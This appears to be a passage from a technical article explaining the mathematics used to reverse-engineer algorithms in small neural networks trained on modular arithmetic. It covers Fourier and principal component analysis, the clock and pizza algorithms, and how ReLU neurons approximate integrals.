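# The mathematics needed to read the algorithms that neural networks learn

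## What it means to read an algorithm from a network's weights

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs. Some work in mechanistic interpretability aims to recover an algorithm, a definite procedure for getting from the input to the output.

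Suppose it is 9 o'clock and someone asks what time it will be in 5 hours. One way to answer is to add 9 and 5 to get 14, then subtract 12. Another is to picture a clock face and move the hour hand five places on from the 9. Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do Features Come From?*, start from this question and list two more methods, counting up hour by hour and remembering the answer. All four methods give 2 o'clock, and they agree on every other question of this kind, so the answers alone cannot show which method a person used. The operation is called modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, here 12. Mathematicians write 9 + 5 = 2 (mod 12).

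Networks can solve the same task with different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting. Sun and Toneva turned each procedure into a network and made 100 variants of it, and all 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time. The internal states of the sorting networks had little in common with those of the counting networks. On a scale where 1 means two groups' internal states are indistinguishable, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with each other and 0.01 when compared with the counting procedures.

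### The parts of a small network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying nonlinear functions. The multipliers are its weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over thousands of steps, so that the network's outputs on a set of examples get closer to the correct ones. People design the training procedure but don't choose the final weights themselves.

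In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind today's chatbots, to add two numbers modulo 113. Later studies have often copied its design. Its input is three tokens, the units in which a transformer takes in text: the first number, the second number and an equals sign.

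The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of 128 numbers. The embedding of 9 has no built-in connection with the quantity nine. The forum post *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’ of the Nanda—Lieberum addition* cautions that each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list with a single 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. Nothing in the input indicates that 9 comes after 8, so any order in the embeddings comes from the training examples.

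Attention then moves information between positions. For each position, it weights the other positions by how well their numbers match that position's own, then adds in the weighted sum of their contents. Here it carries information about the two input numbers to the equals sign.

The next layer has 512 neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function to the total. In this network the function is ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with 0. With weights 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the neuron outputs 2. The inputs 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so it outputs 0. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of neuron layers could do no more than a single layer of multiplying and adding.

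A last round of multiplication produces 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the network's prediction. With these dimensions, the network has roughly 226,000 weights.

### Turns, shuffles and waves

Two pieces of mathematics recur in what people have found inside such networks. One is the group, a set of actions in which any two combine to make another action in the set, and each can be undone by an action in the set. Clock turns form a group. A turn of 9 hours followed by a turn of 5 is also a turn, and a turn of 7 undoes a turn of 5. The Gradient's introductory essay *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* gives shrinking an image as an example of an action that can't be undone, because many different images shrink to the same small one and no action can recover the right original.

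The order of card shuffles matters, unlike the order of clock turns. Suppose three cards are stacked A, B, C from the top. One shuffle swaps the top two cards, and another moves the top card to the bottom. Swapping first gives B, A, C, and then moving the top card gives A, C, B. Moving the top card first gives B, C, A, and then swapping gives C, B, A. Shuffles still form a group, since every shuffle has another that reverses it, but a method that works for clock turns may fail on shuffles.

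The other piece is the wave, a sine or cosine. Its frequency is the number of full cycles it completes across the whole range of inputs. The list 1, 0, −1, 0 is a single cosine that completes one cycle over four places, so "a cosine of frequency 1 and height 1" describes it completely. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list as a sum of sines and cosines of different frequencies. To find how much of each wave the list contains, it multiplies the list by that wave, place by place, and adds up the products.

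| Wave | Its values | Sum of products with 1, 0, −1, 0 | Sum of products with 1, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (frequency 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine, frequency 1 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sine, frequency 1 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine, frequency 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |

For the first list, only one wave has a non-zero sum. The second list, a one-hot vector, looks simpler but needs three waves. The transform loses no information in either case, but it shortens the description only for some lists. The usual formula for a list u with P places combines each cosine and sine into one complex number: û(k) = Σ u(x) · e^(−2πikx/P), where the sum runs over x from 0 to P − 1.

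Writing the turns of a clock as matrices (grids of numbers) gives the waves. For other groups, irreducible representations, which are matrices that cannot be split into smaller blocks, play the same role.

### What a reading should achieve

The weights are already a complete description of the network. A person could use all 226,000 numbers to do the multiplications by hand and get the same predictions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes this point about neuron-by-neuron descriptions, which are perfectly accurate but miss the underlying structure. The goal of reverse-engineering is to find a description, much shorter than the weights, that a person can use to predict what the network does.

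Nanda and colleagues' network shows how short a description of an algorithm can be. The logits for all pairs of inputs form a block of 113 × 113 × 113 numbers, about 1.4 million. Nanda and colleagues approximated the whole block by a sum of waves at five frequencies, each with one fitted height, because they read the network as in effect turning clock hands at five different speeds. That sum accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. When they used it in place of the real logits, the error on pairs outside the training set fell to about a fifth of what it had been. This is good evidence that the five waves produce the network's correct answers. The change in error also shows that the description doesn't match the network exactly, and a full account would still have to explain the remaining 5% of the variance.

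*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses readings of networks to prove guarantees about how well they perform. Proofs that drew on less understanding of the network were longer, though the paper calls this correlation only suggestive. The more compact proofs, however, gave weaker guarantees.

There is some disagreement about what should be short. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that looks for a short description of the weights a network relies on for a given input, and describes this as a stand-in for the real goal, a short description of the computation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes description length part of a formal theory, but notes that standard measures of complexity model human readers poorly because they assume unlimited computing capacity. A description could be very short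 by such a measure and still be too hard for people to follow.

There is also no agreed test for whether a reading is valid. Sun and Toneva say the field has no precise notion of validity, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise finds no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In practice, a reading is a proposal, and other researchers judge it by how much it leaves out and how well its predictions hold.

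### Why arithmetic became the test bed

Researchers study modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, because the whole task fits in a table, though Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a neural network to do it. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and check it on all the others. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) popularised these tables in *Grokking*. They compare the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku and note that such experiments can be reproduced quickly on one graphics processor. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so any structure in the embeddings must come from the table. The researcher also knows the mathematics of the right answer in advance, which is rarely true of language.

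Power and colleagues found a puzzling delay when they trained a network on division modulo 97. The network fitted the training examples almost perfectly in under a thousand steps but took nearly a million to do as well on examples outside the training set. They called this grokking. A network that groks generalises, or handles new cases correctly, long after it has memorised the training examples.

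Nanda and colleagues found that the general method builds up gradually and is already in place before accuracy on new pairs jumps. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on so many wrong labels that they scored 0.40%. The wave pattern was still present in their weights, and idealised networks built from that pattern scored 95.8%. Someone who saw only the failing networks' scores would have concluded that they had learned nothing about addition.

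### Natural to the network, easy for people

A *machine-natural algorithm* is a method that training reliably produces in networks, whether or not a person would think of it. On present evidence, the wave method for modular addition is one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports cosine-shaped weights in every training run of a plain two-layer network started from random weights, with each of its 512 neurons settling on a single frequency. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also finds periodic features in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers given as pictures.

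"Reliably" needs a qualification, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a different circuit, and simple layered networks used far more frequencies than transformers did. An algorithm is natural to a certain kind of network under a certain kind of training, and how widely it occurs beyond those conditions has to be checked case by case.

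A *human-preferred framing* is a description that someone chooses because people find it easy, such as a word, a single direction or a list of clean steps. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may contain concepts with no natural human description, and note that most research nevertheless concentrates on concepts people readily understand. The term concerns why someone described a method in a certain way, whereas the previous term concerns where the method comes from, so the two are not opposites. For clock arithmetic, "add, then subtract 12 if necessary" and "turn the hand of a clock" are both easy framings, but only the second is close to what these networks do.

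The wave method uses Fourier decomposition, which people invented and use daily to process sound and images. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, an account of how a language model adds, calls it a common mathematical technique, while granting that representing a number by a set of circles probably looks alien. The method is unnatural only in the sense that people do not add this way. The human method is hardly the obvious one here anyway, because a network that receives 113 unordered symbols has no quantities to subtract from.

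### A short list of tools, or a growing one

Nanda and colleagues had to know the Fourier transform to read the five waves out of the weights. It is a *mathematical tool*, here meaning a reusable piece of mathematics in which a learned computation can be stated briefly. Someone who didn't know it would have seen no pattern in the 226,000 numbers. This could be a problem for reading larger networks, which may use mathematics that nobody has thought to try on them.

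The Fourier transform used for modular addition is a special case of group representation theory, so the two may be one tool at different levels of generality. However, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studied networks that learn other groups, called Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". If that is right, each new task may need a new tool.

Earlier researchers had reported that networks that multiply modulo a prime use all frequencies at once, with no apparent short description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) reorders the numbers by the power of 3 that yields each one modulo 113, and four frequencies then stand out. Power and colleagues had already noted that, with zero left out, multiplication modulo a prime p is addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabeled. The reordering could count as a new tool or as the old one with new labels,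 and the choice affects how fast the list of tools seems to grow.

Theory might also predict which mathematical tool is needed before anyone examines the network. For a simplified network whose neurons square their input, Edelman and colleagues proved that training tends towards a solution that must consist of waves. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived the same waves from statistics of the training examples, without assuming that Fourier analysis was relevant to the task. These results concern small tables with exact rules. Language models, some of which represent numbers on circles or helices, learn from much messier data. It is still unclear whether interpreters can manage with a small set of tools that theory predicts, or will need more tools for every new task.

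## Finding the coordinates in which the weights become simple

Programmers usually represent a network's weights as one number for each pair of an input and a hidden unit. In those coordinates, the weights of a network that does modular addition (adding hours on a clock) look like noise. The first step in interpreting a network is to find coordinates in which most of the numbers are close to zero. For modular addition, the discrete Fourier transform gives those coordinates.

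### The Fourier procedure

1. Treat each row of a weight matrix as a function of the input number. The embedding matrix in Nanda and colleagues' transformer has 128 rows, and each row holds 113 values, one for every input from 0 to 112.
2. Apply the discrete Fourier transform to each row. With 113 places there are only 56 frequencies to look at, because a cosine of frequency k and one of frequency 113 − k have the same values at whole numbers.
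3. Work out how much of the variance each frequency carries across all the rows. Waves of different frequencies don't overlap (their place-by-place products add up to zero), so the shares sum to 100%.
4. Repeat the calculation for each neuron's own weights, and sort the neurons by dominant frequency.
5. Read off each neuron's phase, which is how far its wave is shifted along the cycle.

The same sums give both the size and the phase of a wave. For the list 1, 1, −1, −1, multiplying place by place by the frequency-1 cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) and adding gives 2. Doing the same with the frequency-1 sine (0, 1, 0, −1) also gives 2. These equal amounts of cosine and sine mean an angle of 45°, an eighth of a cycle, so the wave peaks half a place after the start. The constant and the frequency-2 cosine both give 0, so one frequency, one size and one phase describe the list completely.

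Stopping after step 3 can hide the pattern. Plain layered networks can use every available frequency, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes. In He and colleagues' network, trained on addition modulo 23, each neuron had only one frequency, but together they covered all 11. An average over a layer like this can look flat even though every row is a wave of a single frequency.

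Some neurons have no dominant frequency. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* identifies them by dividing the size of each neuron's largest wave by the average size of all its waves. This ratio is 2 to 3 for random weights. In networks trained on addition modulo 97, it was above 7.5 for most neurons and below 5 for the rest. Removing the neurons with low ratios changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

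Each neuron in the modulo 97 networks has one set of weights for the first number, another for the second and a third for the answers. In the high-scoring neurons, the phase of the answer weights was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases. The network that He and colleagues studied applies the same weights to both numbers, so the same rule predicts an answer phase of twice the input phase, which is what they found. The rule suits the way neurons combine two waves into a sum, and we would not expect it to hold if the weights were wavy for some unrelated reason.

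### Five frequencies modulo 113

The best-known use of the procedure began with Tom Lieberum, who built a minimal version of the grokking task and noticed that values inside the network repeated at regular intervals. Neel Nanda then reverse-engineered the weights, and the two published the result with three colleagues in 2023. They trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs, and it learned to handle the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

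The transform of the embeddings had only six frequencies of more than negligible size. Five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) played a significant part in later layers, and Nanda and colleagues named these the key frequencies. The sixth did not, so a frequency can be strong in the embeddings even if the rest of the network doesn't use it.

They then followed the five frequencies through the network. Its attention layer has four parallel units, called heads. For each head, a formula with a single frequency accounted for about 98% or more of the variance in how strongly the head attended to the first number. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with one key frequency accounted for over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output, and it fit the other 79 less well. The weights from neurons to logits form a 113 × 512 matrix. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced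 this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its overall size.

Nanda and colleagues also deleted frequencies from the logits to test whether the network depends on these waves, since a good fit does not prove that it does. Deleting any one key frequency made the predictions much worse, while deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the error by 70%.

Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, also used waves but ended up with three or four frequencies each. One had 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another had 40, 44 and 53. An interpreter can reuse the Fourier coordinates across these networks but has to find the frequencies again for each one. The weights are also easier to read after training has finished. The spectrum of the embeddings became much more concentrated between roughly 9,400 and 14,000 passes, while the network was losing its memorised answers.

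### Principal components need no guess

The Fourier transform worked because Nanda and colleagues put the input numbers in their usual order around a cycle, which was a guess about the task. Principal component analysis needs no such guess, because the order of the inputs doesn't affect the result. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the first component as the direction in which the data vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones.

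*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) applied this analysis to the embeddings of networks that multiply. About ten components explained 95% of the variance for each of four moduli between 113 and 165. An interpreter can learn from this count how many dimensions need explaining, but not what they mean. Ten dimensions could hold a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, but they could also hold many other structures.

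Principal components also often fail to separate waves of equal strength, because any rotated mixture of the waves captures just as much variance. Grouping the neurons by frequency first helps. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) did this for addition networks and found the principal components of each group. In three network designs, two components accounted for more than 99% of the variance, so the group's states lay on a flat disc. In a fourth design, four components accounted for about 25% each, and the states lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

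Barez and colleagues object to principal component analysis because principal components must be at right angles, whereas the features of interest in a network often overlap. They add that the method did worse than most alternatives in recent benchmarks on detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour. Fourier waves are also at right angles, but in clock arithmetic we have an independent reason to expect them.

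Guessing the coordinates and computing principal components are most useful together. The first ten principal components capture at least as much variance as any other ten directions, so we can test a guess by comparing it with them. The larger the gap in variance, the weaker the guess. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) made this comparison for a language model's internal count of characters in a line of text. Waves captured at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, so they were a good guess.

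### Reordering the numbers for multiplication

A poor choice of coordinates can make simple weights look complicated. For networks that multiply, a Fourier transform taken with the numbers in their usual order shows every frequency in use. Nguyen attributes this to using a transform suited to addition.

Multiplication modulo 7 becomes addition on a clock with six hours if we replace each number from 1 to 6 with its position in the list of powers of 3. Modulo 7, these powers run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. If we count positions from 0, the number 2 is at position 2 and the number 6 is at position 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their positions to get 5, then look up position 5, which holds the number 5. This is correct because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When the positions add up to 6 or more, we subtract 6. For 4 × 5, the positions are 4 and 5, which add up to 9 and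 so become 3, and position 3 holds the number 6.

Now suppose that a neuron's weights form a single cosine over the positions:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Weight | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In the usual order, from 1 to 6, the same weights are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, and the wave is no longer visible. If the number 0 is given weight 0, the ordinary Fourier transform splits the weights over all three available frequencies, in shares of about 10%, 24% and 66%. If another neuron holds the matching sine, the two neurons together give each frequency exactly a third. A standard result about Gauss sums shows that the split is also even for every other prime modulus, so one wave over the positions looks like an equal mixture of all the frequencies over the numbers.

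The example may also explain why the spectra of multiplication networks often lean towards either cosines or sines. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported this pattern and proposed a ratio to track it during training. Modulo 7, the numbers x and 7 − x are always three positions apart, halfway around the cycle. A wave of odd frequency over the positions has opposite values at those two numbers, so it consists only of sines when the numbers are put back in their usual order, while a wave of even frequency has equal values there and consists only of cosines.

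The number 3 is a generator modulo 7 because its powers reach every non-zero number. The powers of 2 only reach 1, 2 and 4, so 2 isn't a generator. The number 5 is also a generator, and its powers run through the same cycle as those of 3 in reverse. An interpreter can use any generator, since changing it only relabels the frequencies. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) proves a related result for square tables of weights. A table is circulant if each row repeats the row above, shifted one place along. If reordering a table by one generator makes it circulant, reordering it by any other generator does too.

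For modulus 113 the cycle has 112 positions, as *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes. Zero has no position in it, and when the modulus isn't prime, the non-zero numbers don't form a single cycle. For such moduli, *Multiplication Beyond Groups* reports spectra that fall into blocks. The block pattern stayed the same across random starts, although the strongest frequencies differed.

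### When the waves are square

The largest sinusoid in a neuron's weights may capture only part of their shape. In the ReLU networks of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (March 2026), the input weights are close to a square wave. Most sit near one of two levels, with in-between values only where the sign changes. A single sinusoid can capture at most 81% of the variance of a perfect square wave. The rest comes from sinusoids at 3, 5, 7 and so on times the main frequency, with amplitudes 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on of the main one's.

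The measured weights fall between a cosine and a square wave. In wide networks, the component at three times the main frequency had 0.22 times the amplitude of the main one, compared with 0.33 for a perfect square wave. At five times the main frequency, the ratio was 0.07 instead of 0.20. About 68% of the weights were close to one of the square wave's two levels, compared with 27% in networks whose neurons square their input and about 30% for a pure cosine.

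ReLU alone does not produce this shape, because He and colleagues also used ReLU and found that cosines fit their weights almost perfectly. The two studies differ in the modulus, the training data and whether both inputs share weights, so the cause is unclear.

To test how much the wave's shape matters, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* builds idealised networks. It keeps each neuron's dominant frequency and three phases, discards the heights, and generates new weights from perfect waves. Networks trained on data with 30% wrong labels scored 0.40%, but their idealised versions reached 95.8% with square waves for the inputs and cosines for the answers. With cosines throughout, accuracy was 94.3%, so the square shape added only 1.5 percentage points. Applying the same procedure to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1 in 97, so the procedure alone does not create the method.

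The 95.8% measures what a person can recover from the weights, not what the network does with them. Setting all the heights to 1 makes weak waves count as much as strong ones.

Phases can also reveal waves that don't show up in a spectrum, so a flat spectrum is weak evidence that a network has no wave structure. When networks trained on correct labels had only just memorised their examples, no ReLU neuron scored above 7.5, and the average score of 2.57 was no better than that of random weights. Yet idealised networks built from their frequencies and phases scored 85%.

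A failed extraction is also weak evidence. Networks that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU scored 99.6%, but their idealised versions scored under 1%. In these networks, the answer phases either matched the sum of the input phases or differed from it by half a turn. The paper does not explain the networks' algorithm.

### Waves that come from smoothness alone

Principal components can look like sine waves even when nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* demonstrates this effect for signals that vary smoothly over time or space. Dyer and Kording's article is a commentary on that paper.

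*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example from brain recordings. Suppose many brain cells respond with the same bell-shaped bump z(t), each slightly early or late. A bump with a small time shift τ is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the slope of the bump. The slope is positive and then negative, like one cycle of a sine wave. Although no cell oscillates, the analysis returns the bump, then something like a sine wave, then a faster wave.

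Random drift can also produce smooth curves that are easy to mistake for learned shapes. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018), the principal components of a 1,000-step random walk in 10,000 dimensions closely matched cosines. Plotting one against another traces a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that swings at two frequencies at once. The forum post *the purposeful drunkard* discusses the same problem in plots of a transformer's activations from layer to layer. According to a comment there, the first component explains at least 61% of the variance in a random walk, so a large share doesn't rule out drift.

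Among the waves from a random walk, however, the slowest carries the most variance and each faster one carries less. The modulus-113 network doesn't fit this pattern, since its lowest key frequency is 14. Its inputs also had no built-in order that could have made the weights smooth. Moments in time, positions in a text and layers of a network do have an order, so waves over them need a stricter test.

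One such test is to run the same analysis on artificial data that are just as smooth but otherwise random. Shuffling the real data is not enough, because it also destroys the smoothness, so the real data would stand out from the shuffled data whether or not they oscillated. *Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* describes a better method, which keeps the amplitude at each frequency in a signal but randomises the phases. The study made 500 artificial datasets this way and used them to decide how many of the real components to keep.

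The Fourier transform needs a similar check, because enough waves can fit anything. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found waves at two and three times the basic frequency in an image network's response to curves. Simulated responses containing only the basic wave and a matching amount of noise had about a hundredth as much power at those frequencies, so noise did not explain the extra waves.

Agreement with a separate measurement also helps show that a pattern is real. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses principal components to plot how small transformers change during training, and warns that random drift alone can produce turning points in such plots. The paper treats the trend in its own plots as meaningful only because the networks' error on unfamiliar kinds of input followed the same trend.

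## Working out what the nonlinear step computes

An interpreter who knows which frequencies a network uses still doesn't know its algorithm. In a network that does modular addition, the embeddings hold waves in the first number and waves in the second, but the logits hold waves in their sum. Adding the separate waves together can't produce waves in the sum. If each answer's score were a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, right and wrong answers would have the same average score over all pairs of inputs, so the right answers couldn't always score highest. The network therefore needs a nonlinear step, and the interpreter has to work out how that step combines the two numbers.

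### Multiplying sines and cosines to add angles

Nanda and colleagues read their network as turning clock hands. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm and divide it into three steps:

1. Put each number on a circle. For frequency k and modulus p, neighbouring numbers are an angle w = 2πk/p apart, so the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa).
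2. Multiply the coordinates of a and b to get the point for their sum. Its cosine is cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and its sine is sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
3. Score each possible answer c by how well its own point lines up with the point for the sum. The score works out as cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

To add 9 + 5 on an ordinary clock, we measure angles from 12 o'clock. The number 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

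Step 2 needs to multiply a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. Attention can do this because the weight it gives to one input can depend on the other. A ReLU neuron has no such direct way to multiply. Nanda and colleagues described the waves that enter the neurons and the waves that leave them, but *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that they did not explain how the neurons turn the incoming waves into the outgoing ones.

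### Averaging two points and doubling the angle

Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention weights were constant, which removes attention as a source of products. One such network still learned addition modulo 59 with 100% accuracy. Its method, which they call the pizza algorithm, starts from the same circle but works inside it:

1. Put a and b on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points.
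3. Double the midpoint's angle.
4. Score each answer by how well it lines up with the result.

The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, halfway between the centre and the rim. Doubling its angle gives 14 o'clock, or 2. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1 o'clock, opposite 7, and doubling its angle also gives 2. The midpoints for any one answer therefore lie along a line through the centre, in two opposite slices of the pizza.

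ReLU neurons can double an angle without multiplying. Two of them make an absolute value, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Both expressions equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and the gap between them is never more than about 0.17. Turning the axes by 45° gives the matching approximation to sin 2t. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one related network and found 44 neurons working on a single circle. Their combined output closely followed a wave in the doubled angle, so a larger group of neurons can improve on the two-term formula.

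### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

The midpoint has a length as well as a direction. Standard identities for adding cosines and adding sines give it as

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The bracket is a point on the rim at half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front is the distance from the centre, sometimes with a minus sign. A minus sign moves the midpoint to the opposite slice, and doubling the angle removes the difference. The distance remains, so the pizza score is

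|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

On an ordinary clock, the first factor is 1 for two equal numbers, 0.87 for numbers two hours apart and 0.5 for numbers four hours apart. For numbers six hours apart it is 0, so every answer gets the same score. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums, but all three have their midpoint at the centre of the clock. With an odd modulus no two numbers are opposite, but some pairs are nearly so. For modulus 59 the factor falls to about 0.03 in the worst case, so a small error elsewhere in the network can change the answer.

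Zhong and colleagues proved that this factor appears whenever a function treats the two inputs alike and is only a sum of their sines and cosines. Any network that only adds the two embeddings before its nonlinear step therefore has this weakness, whatever its neurons do afterwards.

Zhong and colleagues also used the factor to tell the two algorithms apart. In the clock algorithm, the right answer's score doesn't depend on how far apart the inputs are. Among pairs that were equally far apart, 17% of the total spread in that score remained for the network with constant attention, and 85% for one with ordinary attention. When they kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula for about 75%.

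Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from constant to ordinary. Networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. These results cover only networks whose embeddings form circles, which were about 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy. Others had embeddings on lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later work. Clock and pizza also may not be two separate algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* describes the contrast between adding angles and adding points, while *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure.

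Using several frequencies reduces the trouble with opposite inputs, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network scored 32.8% with one circle, but with three it scored 91.4% in one test and 99.7% in another.

The network also had three companion circles, on which each number sits at twice its usual angle. Two inputs that are opposite on the main circle are therefore close together on its companion. The companion adds −cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c) to the score, which favours the right answer most strongly exactly where the main circle gives no help. Alone, the companions scored only 16.7%, as we might expect, because their contribution is the sum of one part that depends on a and another that depends on b.

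### Each neuron as a rectangle under a curve

Yip and colleagues object that running every possible input through the neurons, as Zhong and colleagues did, confirms the doubling but does not explain why hundreds of neurons with different weights should produce it. They looked for the explanation in the phases. Their main network had constant attention, modulus 59, 512 neurons and four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). Most neurons had one dominant frequency, and its output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase. A straight line fitted this relation with an R-squared above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit).

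Leaving out the distance factor, a neuron with input phase φ therefore contributes

ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

to the score of answer c. The network adds up these contributions over neurons with many different phases. If the phases cover the whole circle, the sum is a numerical integration, a method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, the expression above sets its height, and the size of the neuron's weights sets its width.

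The exact area takes four steps to find:

1. Write θ for w(a + b)/2 + φ, the angle inside the ReLU. The second wave becomes cos(2θ − D), where D = w(a + b − c).
2. Split that wave into cos 2θ · cos D + sin 2θ · sin D. The ReLU part has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the sine part adds up to zero over the full circle.
3. The ReLU is zero wherever cos θ is negative. What remains is cos D times the area under cos θ · cos 2θ from −90° to 90°.
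4. Replace cos 2θ by 1 − 2 sin²θ and write u for sin θ. The area becomes that under 1 − 2u² from u = −1 to u = 1, which is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3.

The integral is thus 2/3 · cos w(a + b − c), which is the clock score times a constant that doesn't affect which answer scores highest. The angle doubles because the output phase is twice the input phase, so from one neuron to the next, the phase of the wave in c changes twice as much as that of the wave inside the ReLU.

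A modest number of neurons gives a fair estimate. For the right answer, if the rectangles are equally wide and one is centred on the peak, 12 neurons give an area of 0.72 and 24 give 0.68. The true area is 0.67. In the trained network, the sums for the four frequencies differed from the true integrals by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error without running every input, but it is much looser than these measured errors.

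They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different random starting weights and training examples. Of all 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and another 27 had fewer than ten neurons that didn't match. In the group of 100, the doubled phase held with an R-squared above 0.9 at every key frequency in 78 networks. That group had 358 combinations of network and frequency, and 82% of them had integration errors below 0.1. This interpretation describes many of the networks well, but only about half of the 151 fully met both the frequency and phase criteria.

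The evidence that the phases are evenly spaced is weaker. Yip and colleagues called the phases roughly uniform if the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring phases was smaller than the mean gap, and 54 of the 100 networks passed. For randomly scattered phases, the two are about equal, so the test shows little more than random scatter. Random phases can still be enough, because a sum over many of them also approximates the integral.

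The clock formula fitted the main network's logits with an R-squared of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the pizza formula, which at first seemed to contradict the pizza reading. Yip and colleagues traced the clock formula's better fit to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave's effect on the score has the same form as the companion circles' effect.

ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|. The |x| part alone produced logits that fitted the pizza formula with an R-squared of 0.99, and the second wave adds its correction through the x part. This correction can make the distance factor much more even. For example, subtracting half of cos w(a − b) from |cos(w(a − b)/2)| keeps the factor between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, instead of letting it range from 0 to 1. A network can therefore use the pizza method and still produce scores that look like those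 of a clock.

### How the neurons' errors cancel

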